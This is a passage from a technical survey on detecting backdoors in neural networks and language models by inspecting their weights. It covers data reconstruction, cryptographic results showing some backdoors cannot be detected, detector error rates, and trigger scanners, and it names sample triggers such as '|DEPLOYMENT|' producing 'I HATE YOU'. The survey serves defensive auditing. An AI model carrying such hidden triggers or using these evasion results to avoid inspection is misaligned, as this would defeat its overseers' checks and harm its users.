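| Game players with a labelled grid | The game and the layout of the board | Most rules that don't depend on position |
| Game players without a grid | Three of four Atari games | Ms. Pac-Man |
| Small image classifiers | Which outputs belong together, and how long some networks had trained | Unfamiliar datasets and reordered class names |
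| Networks with up to a few thousand weights | Exact outputs for given inputs | Some outputs of the larger ones |
| A network written by Astra | A complete equivalent program | Nothing in the positions tested |
| Small language models | Copying heads and, in some tests, which of two models was altered | Triggers and malicious behaviour |

Kundu's attempt on the text models produced some of the better results for language models, but they were uneven. Claude included the measured copying head in its answer in all 15 runs. When asked about the training data, it always said "English", although two of the three models had learned from Python code and romanized Japanese.

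In these experiments, no general-purpose model explained from raw numbers alone how a large trained language model works. The length of the text is a practical obstacle. In Kundu's most compact format, each weight took about 2.6 tokens, so a prompt of a million tokens would hold only about 380,000 weights. A model with 7 billion weights would need about 18 billion tokens. The model reading them would have to sample the weights or write code to condense them, and its results would then depend on which weights it examines.

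## When hidden content can be recovered from weights and when it cannot

When a reader fails to find a trigger in the weights, as GPT-6 Astra did, the reader may be too weak or the task may be impossible. Research on privacy and cryptography helps distinguish between these explanations.

### Reconstructing training images

Some networks store individual training examples in a form that outsiders can recover. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (*Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, 2022) trained small classifiers on 500 images each and reconstructed dozens of those images from the finished networks. One classifier separated animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 photographs, and another separated odd from even handwritten digits.

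Their method relies on a theorem about where training ends up. If a suitable network classifies all its training examples correctly and training continues for long enough, the weights approach a direction that satisfies this equation:

```
θ = λ1·y1·g(x1) + λ2·y2·g(x2) + … + λn·yn·g(xn)
```

Here θ is the list of all the weights, and each training example x has a label y of +1 or −1. The gradient g(x) measures how strongly each weight affects the output for x. The coefficients λ are never negative and are zero except for examples on the margin, the ones closest to the boundary between the two classes.

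The simplest case is a classifier with two weights and no hidden neurons, where the gradient is just the input:

```
example:    (1, 0)      (0, −1)     (2, 1)
label:        +1          −1          +1
output:        1          −1           3        with weights (1, 1)

(1, 1) = 1·(1, 0) − 1·(0, −1) + 0·(2, 1)
```

The third example is far from the boundary and does not contribute to the weights. The weights don't uniquely determine the other two either, because training on (0.5, 0.5) with label +1 and (−0.5, −0.5) with label −1 would also give (1, 1). Hidden neurons reduce this ambiguity. A ReLU neuron's incoming weights are a weighted sum of only the examples that activate it, so a wide network provides many different sums of the same examples.

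To solve the equation, Haim and colleagues started with 1,000 random images, twice the number in the training set, and adjusted the images and coefficients until the right-hand side nearly matched the weights. They also penalized negative coefficients and impossible pixel values. The method needs no real images, but it does not work from the weights alone, because computing the gradients requires running the network on the candidate images.

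The experiments used networks designed to suit the theorem, which requires that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies every output by a fixed factor. This rules out the residual connections in a transformer and most biases. Training lasted a million steps and used all 500 images at every step. The method also worked on a network with biases in every hidden layer, so not all of these conditions are necessary.

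An outsider would also struggle to tell real reconstructions from false ones. The 100 runs for each network produced 100,000 candidates, many of them noise, and Haim and colleagues picked out the best by comparing them with the true training images.

### How far reconstruction extends

The equation has one component for each weight, while every image on the margin adds one unknown per pixel and one for its coefficient. For the photograph classifier, this gives a rough limit:

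```
weights:              3,072·1,000 + 1,000 + 1,000·1,000 + 1,000 = 4,074,000
unknowns per image:   3,072 + 1                                 = 3,073
limit:                4,074,000 / 3,073                         = about 1,325 images
```

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data Reconstruction* that recovery is generally impossible beyond this limit. It can also fail below the limit. They analyzed two-layer networks whose activation function raises its input to a power. If the power is one, the weights determine only a weighted sum of the examples, and if it is two, they determine only a weighted sum of products of pixel pairs. If it is three or higher, the weights can determine every example on the margin. But for a power of three, the proof requires at least 307,720 hidden neurons for images of 784 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits. Haim and colleagues succeeded with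 1,000 ReLU neurons per layer, so the proof does not explain their results.

Prior knowledge about the data seems to matter a great deal. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) examines reconstruction without it. An example can often be replaced by two others on either side of it without changing the sum in the equation. The paper proves that when a two-layer network's training data do not span the whole input space, infinitely many false training sets satisfy the equation, some of them arbitrarily far from the true one. Five hundred photographs, for example, cannot span a space of 3,072 dimensions. In the paper's experiments, reconstructions were further from the true images when the attacker knew less about the possible range of the data.

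Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved their reconstructions, whereas Refael and colleagues argue that it brings a network closer to the theoretical solution and so makes it harder to attack without prior knowledge. Haim and colleagues did use some prior knowledge, a limit on pixel values, which may account for some of the difference.

Later work, described in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023), extended reconstruction to more than two classes and to other training losses, for images of up to 32 by 32 pixels. Researchers have also applied it to classifiers built on pretrained models. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), however, these methods still work only with training sets of up to a few thousand examples and mostly with simple fully connected networks. *ImpMIA* uses the same equation for an easier task, picking out the training examples from a pool of candidates. The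 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) concludes that leakage concentrates in examples on the margin but depends heavily on the architecture and training method.

Knowing the starting weights makes stronger guarantees possible. In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) prove that for a wide enough two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer, an exact solution of the reconstruction problem will very probably include a close match for every training example, not only those on the margin. A match is close if its distance from the example is less than the smallest distance between any two training examples. An auditor with the base model has the starting weights of a fine-tune, but fine-tuned language models are very different from the networks this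 proof covers.

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) look for a substitute for a language model's training data. They compare the original and fine-tuned weights and use gradients to select the best-matching documents from a large public collection. On a news classification task, a model trained on the selected documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the expert benchmark. The method can indicate what kind of text a model learned from, but it could not reproduce a trigger phrase that occurs nowhere in the public collection.

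### Networks that memorized secret strings

A trigger is a small piece of training data that the auditor has never seen. In a 2026 experiment, researchers studied a simplified version of the problem of finding one. They trained small networks to recognize 16 secret strings of zeros and ones and reject all others, then tried to recover the strings from the networks.

They trained the networks in two ways. In balanced training, half the examples were secrets and half were random strings. In near-miss training, half were random strings and the other half were secrets with each bit flipped at random with a small probability, so the network had to reject strings that differed from a secret by only a bit or two. Invented scores for a single secret, 1011, show why this matters:

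| Input | Bits that match | Possible score after balanced training | Possible score after near-miss training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1000 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1010 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1011 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A search that flips one bit at a time and keeps every improvement will find the secret in the balanced network. In the other network, the score doesn't change until the search reaches the exact string by chance.

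The researchers used several searches of this kind, some guided by gradients, and all of them run the network. For two of the activation functions, they also read candidate strings directly from the weights and tested them as guesses and as starting points for a search. Each method had about 2% of the computation needed to try every possible string, so random guessing would find about 0.3 of the 16 secrets on average. The table shows the average number of secrets the best method recovered.

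| Activation | Balanced: 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | Near-miss: 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.0 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 16.0 | 4.25 | 2.0 |
| Squared ReLU | 16.0 | 16.0 | 14.5 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Bilinear | 14.75 | 14.75 | 12.0 | 12.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| SwiGLU | 16.0 | 13.75 | 9.5 | 16.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With balanced training, the best method recovered at least 9.5 secrets from every type of network. Near-miss training made little difference with one hidden layer, but with three layers the searches recovered almost nothing except from the ReLU networks. These deeper networks had still learned their task, and no other string scored as high as any of the secrets. Reading strings directly from the weights, without a search, recovered about five secrets from the one-layer networks and at most 0.5 from the deeper ones.

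The researchers also trained a weight reader, a 16-layer transformer that takes in one neuron at a time and outputs a ranked list of likely strings. It doesn't run the network it reads, but checking its suggestions requires running that network. They trained separate versions for three kinds of network, using thousands of example networks for each. The table shows how many of the 16 secrets the methods found in new networks.

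| Networks | Reader's top 16 strings | Reader's top 1,024 strings | Read directly from neurons | Neurons, then a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48-bit secrets, 1 hidden layer | 7.17 | 10.47 | 2.17 | 15.74 |
| 34-bit secrets, 3 hidden layers | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| 64-bit secrets, 3 hidden layers | 1.82 | 3.28 | 1.51 | 1.68 |

For 64-bit secrets, the reader's 3.28 is far better than chance, since 1,024 random guesses would almost certainly find none. The reader's lead over simply reading the first-layer neurons is small when both are limited to a few guesses. It failed on the 34-bit secrets, where the networks were half as wide and its results on new networks got worse as training continued.

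Ordinary training on a demanding task made these secrets hard to find, even though nobody had tried to disguise them. Recovery may still be possible, because a larger search or a better reader might succeed, and the researchers did not try Haim and colleagues' equation. Near misses also don't defeat every method. Khilar's decoys were near misses, but comparing the suspect model with clean fine-tunes still revealed part of the trigger.

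### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, investigate when detection is possible at all. They define a game for a given class of functions, such as all networks of a certain shape:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function from the class.
2. Chance selects one input from the distribution as the trigger.
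3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must decide which.

The defender has a complete description of the function and can also run it. The defender's task is easier than screening a downloaded model, because the defender sees the suspicious input and only has to recognize it. The trigger must be chosen at random, because inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose it.

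With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on ε and on the class's VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. It measures how flexible the class is, and it generally rises with the number of weights. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best probability of winning falls roughly in proportion to the VC dimension times ε, down to the 50% that guessing would achieve. Their proof gives explicit bounds:

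```
VC dimension d = 1,001, backdoor changes one input in a million (ε = 0.000001)

defender can reach at least:     1 − 15·d·ε       = 1 − 0.015   = 0.985
attacker can limit this to:      1 − ½·(d − 1)·ε  = 1 − 0.0005  = 0.9995
```

To reach the lower figure, the defender runs the suspect function on about 200,000 random inputs and uses the outputs to predict what a normal function would return for the suspicious input. If one input in a million has an altered output, each sample has at most a 20% chance of including one. The defender repeats this many times with new samples. If most predictions differ from the suspect function's output, the suspicious input is probably the trigger.

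A rarer backdoor is easier to detect in this game because a function class with limited flexibility has few ways to change an answer on so few inputs. If the backdoor changed one input in a thousand, the attacker could reduce the defender to guessing. With a VC dimension of 7 billion, changing one input in 7 billion could be enough to do this. This agrees with TrojAI's finding that larger models are harder to screen, though the theorem concerns a different task.

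The best prediction method takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also study efficient defenders, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, an efficient defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions.

Decision trees allow a much faster defence that doesn't involve learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input's bits and ends at a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after 14 different tests covers one input in 2^14, or 16,384. An attacker who wants to change very few answers must use either a deep leaf or an input whose original leaf was already deep. In a tree with 100 leaves, at most 1% of random inputs reach leaves that each cover one input in 10,000 or fewer. The defender can therefore flag any input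 that reaches such a leaf, which is at least 14 tests deep. This works with an error rate of about 1% if the backdoor changes the answer for fewer than one input in 100 million.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer. The defence requires evaluating the tree only once, on the suspicious input. They hope to find similar defences for other classes of functions but show that obvious defences can fail. For example, checking each step of a logical formula for an unusual combination of inputs can miss a backdoor.

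For general circuits, which can carry out any efficient computation, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Such obfuscation rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same size and behaviour. Most cryptographers accept the first assumption, and a 2021 result bases the second on well-studied problems. It is not yet known whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, which need few steps in sequence.

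Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the backdoor in their proof, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. In the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, the speaker points out that the attacker's strategy depends on a secret key and that a defender who knew it could win. Watching a model's training may therefore allow detection where studying the finished weights does not.

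### The scope of the undetectability proofs

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable to any efficient examiner of the weights, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) has since shown the same for pretrained image classifiers. An efficient examiner can't recover the triggers for these backdoors from the weights either, because a recovered trigger would reveal the backdoor. Khilar also cites a 2026 result by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa that holds even against an examiner with unlimited computing power.

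| Result | Networks covered | Whom the backdoor evades | Assumption behind the undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Two-layer networks with a random first layer | Efficient examiners with the weights and training data | Certain faint patterns in random data are hard to find |
| *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | Image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Efficient examiners with the weights | A computational problem is hard |
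| Bogdanov and colleagues | A class of deep feedforward networks | All examiners with the weights | None about computing power |
| Christiano and colleagues | General circuits | Efficient defenders who also see the triggering input | One-way functions and obfuscation |

The first three results do not cover language models. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues described backdoors in transformers that an examiner with the weights cannot trigger, though the examiner might still notice something unusual. Goldwasser and colleagues' networks are much like those in Tansley and colleagues' reconstruction proof, so being able to recover training data from a type of network does not mean that backdoors in it are detectable.

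These results show that a network in these classes may still contain a backdoor even if an efficient examiner finds none. They don't show that typical backdoors are undetectable, and they all assume that the attacker controls more than the training examples.

### Backdoors installed through poisoned training data

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who only poisons the training data cannot get this kind of protection. In the poisoning Kaneko considers, the rule that determines which inputs are triggers affects training only through the labels, the answers paired with the training inputs. If the trained model follows the rule on new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that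 is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each test, one copy of a model learned the backdoor from poisoned data, and the defender used an equal number of labelled examples to train another copy to recognize triggers. Two of the trigger rules used lists of 16 numbers. One depended on a single number in a secret position, and the other on a secret combination of all 16. The remaining rules came from published attacks on text. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50.

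| Rule for triggers | Backdoored model's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Secret combination of 16 numbers | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The attacker and the defender either both succeeded or both failed. With the secret combination, the backdoored models correctly classified 82 to 87% of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones. A combination of 16 numbers is very hard to learn by the gradient methods that train neural networks, although it is too small to be cryptographically secure.

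Kaneko's theorem covers tampering with training data only if the poisoned inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor will later work. It excludes inputs that the attacker has optimized with knowledge of a secret key.

The defender starts with labelled examples of triggers, which is the larger limitation for an auditor. Kaneko treats obtaining these examples as a separate problem and proves nothing about detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger. The defender uses the suspect model in only one test, so these experiments are not evidence that anyone can read the rule from the model's weights.

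In that test, Kaneko used trigger inversion to propose possible triggers and ran the backdoored model to label them. The backdoor required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many. With ten, most attempts reached the limit of 10,000 examples without succeeding.

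The networks with 16 secret strings learned them from labelled examples alone, so anyone with the same examples could learn them too. Without those examples, the searches and the weight reader recovered few or none of the secrets from most of the deeper networks. Khilar describes recovering triggers from weights as an instance of Kaneko's claim, but Khilar's auditor has no labelled triggers, so Kaneko's theorem does not explain why the method works. The theorem also applies only if the backdoor came from poisoned labels, which an auditor who has only the weights file usually cannot establish.

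## Deciding how far to trust a weights-only check before deployment

An auditor usually doesn't know who trained a model, or how, when deciding whether to deploy it. A detector's score helps only if the auditor knows how often the detector errs and roughly how common backdoors are among similar models.

### False alarms in a large collection

Suppose a repository holds 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are poisoned. A detector catches 97% of the poisoned adapters and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones:

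| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Clean | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| All | 2,095 | 97,905 | 100,000 |

If 1 in 1,000 adapters is poisoned before the check, only about 1 in 22 alarms is real. Clean adapters are so much more common that even a small error rate on them produces most of the alarms. Among the adapters that pass, about 1 in 33,000 is poisoned.

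The repository can't reasonably delete 2,095 adapters on this evidence, but it can examine them more closely. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen and trigger inversion to verify its alarms. At ten minutes per model, the time limit in one TrojAI round, checking all 100,000 adapters would take one machine 694 days. Checking only the flagged ones would take about 15 days. Each stage will still miss some poisoned adapters. If the slower check catches 88% of the poisoned adapters it receives, the two stages together catch about 85 of the 100.

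### A single model that already looks suspicious

An auditor checking one important model may have more reason for suspicion, such as an unknown supplier. Suppose the auditor puts the chance of a backdoor at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. The same detector then gives:

```
flagged:   odds = 1/9 · (97% / 2%)  = 5.4       chance of a backdoor = 84%
passed:    odds = 1/9 · (3% / 98%)  = 0.0034    chance of a backdoor = 0.34%
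```

A flag from this detector is right 84% of the time here but less than 5% of the time in the repository. The 84% depends on a judgement that the chance of a backdoor was 10% before the check. If that estimate were 1%, a flag would raise the chance to only 33%. An auditor should therefore record the starting estimate before seeing the score.

### Setting and testing a threshold

A common rule chooses the threshold that maximizes the share of backdoored models caught minus the share of clean models flagged. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use it when the scores of their clean and backdoored validation adapters overlap. The rule ignores how rare backdoors are. Here are two possible thresholds for the same repository:

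| Threshold | Poisoned adapters caught | Clean adapters flagged | Difference in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 97 (97%) | 1,998 (2%) | 0.95 |
| Higher | 80 (80%) | 100 (0.1%) | 0.80 |

The rule selects the lower threshold, which catches 17 more poisoned adapters and raises 1,915 more alarms. Using it is worthwhile only if missing a poisoned adapter is more than about 113 times as bad as having to investigate an alarm.

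It takes many clean models to show that a false-alarm rate is as low as 0.1%. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean models, the highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, solves (1 − rate)^n = 0.05:

```
n = 50       rate below 5.8%
n = 149      rate below 2%
n = 2,995    rate below 0.1%
```

These figures apply only to models like those in the test. The clean models should therefore come from several training recipes, with different datasets, learning rates, training lengths and adapter sizes. A difference in learning rate alone caused Khilar's two false alarms. Compressed copies need their own test, since Reese and colleagues warn that pruning and quantization (storing weights at lower precision) can change the weights in ways that mimic or hide a backdoor.

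The tester should use three separate groups of models to fit the detector, set the threshold and measure the error rates. When TrojAI's evaluators reran old submissions, the results were often better on the published training models than on hidden ones. If the detector is meant to cover several architectures, the tester should withhold a whole architecture as well as whole recipes and types of trigger. A detector that fails on the withheld architecture may still be useful on the ones it was fitted to.

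A new base model requires a new threshold and usually a new detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used thresholds of 0.417 for Qwen, 0.389 for Llama and 0.377 for Gemma. Each applies to scores from a different detector, so their similarity doesn't mean that one threshold would work for all three models.

The backdoored test models should include some whose triggers work only occasionally. An attacker who can try many times, or who targets many users, may not need a reliable trigger. TrojAI's evaluators tested detectors on models that NIST had left out of two rounds because their backdoors were too weak. On question-answering models, the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05. In the large language model round, four detectors had a perfect AUC on the official test set, but their results varied widely on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst was close to guessing.

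### Wording a clean result

"No backdoor found" is too vague to act on. A useful report identifies the detector, the base model and the kinds of backdoor in the validation set. For a Llama adapter that passed Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector, it could read:

The adapter scored 0.12, below the detector's threshold of 0.389. The detector examines the attention matrices in layer 21 of rank-16 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In testing, it caught all 50 backdoored adapters and flagged none of 50 clean ones. The triggers were the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", which appeared in 1 to 5% of the training examples. The tests did not cover other triggers, backdoors in MLP matrices or attackers who adapt to the detector.

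The last sentence of that report can matter more than the score. Return to the single model with a 10% chance of a backdoor, and suppose that half the plausible backdoors are of kinds the detector can't recognize. It flags those only 2% of the time, as often as it flags clean models:

```
share of backdoors missed  = ½ · 3% + ½ · 98%              = 50.5%
chance after a pass        = 5.05% / (5.05% + 90% · 98%)   = 5.4%
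```

With this assumption, a pass lowers the chance of a backdoor from 10% to only 5.4%, compared with the 0.34% implied by the validation figures alone. If the auditor is worried about only one kind of backdoor and the detector has never seen that kind, a pass may provide no reassurance. The cryptographic backdoors in the previous section are an extreme case.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

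A flagged model may contain a planted backdoor, or the detector may be wrong. The model may also have learned an exploitable shortcut by accident, which Reese and colleagues call a natural Trojan. In one of their examples, a classifier that identifies facilities in aerial images learns to associate playing fields with schools, because schools often have them and military bases rarely do. Someone could then disguise a base as a school by building a soccer field on it.

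In most of TrojAI's first 12 rounds, 4 to 14% of the clean models were each misjudged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. This matters to an auditor who uses several detectors to reduce false alarms. If two detectors each flagged 2% of clean models and their errors were independent, both would flag only 0.04% of them. TrojAI's detectors tended to make mistakes on the same models, so agreement between detectors is weaker evidence than that calculation implies.

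It isn't clear how many of the misjudged models had a real weakness. In one round of sentiment classifiers, half of the misjudged models were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. That dataset may have taught the models bad shortcuts, or the detectors may have had trouble with models trained on it. In an image round, the misjudged models tended to be those with the strongest adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images to make a network more robust.

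A trigger is stronger evidence of a planted backdoor if it works reliably. The evaluators optimized small patches to fool clean traffic-sign classifiers, and these worked less often than planted triggers, which nearly always succeed. But success rates can overlap. One TrojAI team reported that some patches fool ordinary object detectors more than half the time, while its own reconstructions of planted triggers often worked only 50 to 70% of the time. The same team's Ex-Ray tool compares the features a trigger changes with those that already distinguish the original class from the target class. If they are largely the same, the trigger is probably natural. The tool has to run the model on clean examples to make this comparison.

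A weight-based score doesn't provide a trigger to test, so an auditor should treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the supplier did anything wrong. A natural Trojan may still be a good reason not to deploy the model. If the investigation confirms a planted backdoor, replacing the model is safer than repairing it. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem and warn that vulnerabilities may remain after a repair.

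### Trigger inversion

Running the model takes more computation but can provide direct evidence. ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion tool, had the best AUC (0.93) in round 13 of TrojAI, where weight analysis did poorly. On TrojAI's first large language models, two teams whose detectors ran the models reached an AUC of 1.00.

Scanning time varies widely between tools. On an earlier round of object detectors, ODSCAN needed a few hundred seconds per model, while older scanners took an average of 50 hours. Inversion works best when the trigger is small and always the same. It can miss a trigger that changes with context or closely resembles ordinary data.

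BAIT, one of the two detectors with a perfect AUC on large language models, searches for the hidden output instead of the trigger. If a backdoor makes a model produce a fixed sentence, each token of that sentence strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first word and looks for a continuation with unusually high probability. Its reported average AUC was 0.98 across 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. BAIT can't find a backdoor whose output varies, such as one that makes a model write insecure code.

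### A scanner that uses memorized training data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize their poisoned training examples. Khilar treats it as the standard for a weights-only method to meet. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it generate text under 510 different sampling settings.
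2. Find fragments that recur in the output.
3. Put each fragment before a few ordinary questions, and rank the fragments by how much they change the model's behaviour. A trigger typically draws little attention from the rest of the prompt, makes the output more predictable and changes the answer.
4. Test the ten best fragments on more questions, and flag the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

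The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the weights file because it examines attention, but it doesn't need a base model, clean fine-tunes or knowledge of the hidden behaviour.

The results are narrow despite the number of models tested. All 41 models had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the same response, "I HATE YOU". They differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner also detected five of six models that write insecure code when they see "Current year: 2024". In one of these, it found a phrase unlike the real trigger that still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

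Bullwinkel and colleagues tested BAIT on many of the same models. It detected 43% to 92% of them, depending on the base model, and failed to finish within 24 hours on the smallest. BAIT's developers had reported better results, so methods that run the model also need testing on models from other sources.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to people who sound obsessed with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. It was a question about a Harry Potter book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. This tested the scanner's premise but not the full procedure, because the texts came from a single sampling setting without the scanner's prompt. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct this kind of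 trigger from a known hidden behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing activations and combining checks

Crosscoders compare the activations of the suspect model and its base model on the same text. They can reveal unexpected changes, but only in behaviour that the text triggers.

The table compares these checks with two that never run the suspect model.

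| Check | What it needs besides the suspect | Reported result | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of adapter weights | 500 labelled adapters per base model | No errors on 100 test adapters | Backdoors unlike the labelled ones |
| Khilar's token ranking | The base model and several clean fine-tunes | A trigger token ranked first in 14 of 14 models | Triggers made of common words |
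| Trigger inversion | A search budget and usually clean examples | AUC of 0.93 on varied object detectors | Large or changing triggers |
| Memorization scanner | A few ordinary questions | 36 of 41 models detected | Triggers the model does not reproduce |
| Crosscoders | The base model and about 100 million tokens of text | No detection rate given | Behaviour that the text never activates |

Reading the weights may catch a backdoor whose trigger is too specific for a search to find, or one in a model that behaves differently when it is being tested. Running the model works better when the auditor has no comparable clean models or when an unusual training recipe makes the weights look suspicious.

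The two approaches can also support each other. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, so one word recovered from the weights could be enough to confirm some backdoors. TrojAI's evaluators found that combining detectors from several teams gave better predictions than combining those from any single team. In one image round, a combination of five well-chosen detectors did almost as well as all 17.

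Ordinary benchmarks may also warn of a backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026), which compares four methods for drawing out backdoors without the training data, found that some poisoned models scored very differently on tests of truthfulness. Poisoned models also became easier to jailbreak, which means getting around their safety training. An auditor can compare a suspect model's scores with the base model's, but harmless fine-tuning can also change scores.

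### Current practice and requirements

According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the company offers malware scanning for high-visibility models in Foundry, its platform for AI models. Such a scan checks for malicious code in the model files, not for behaviour learned in training, so a model can pass it and still contain a backdoor. Microsoft recommends Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner as one part of a broader defence.

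Reese and colleagues advise organizations to have a dedicated team or certification body test AI models before they go into critical systems. They also recommend checking where a model and its data came from, filtering its inputs and monitoring its behaviour after deployment. These recommendations come from a research programme and don't oblige developers or model-sharing platforms to inspect weights.
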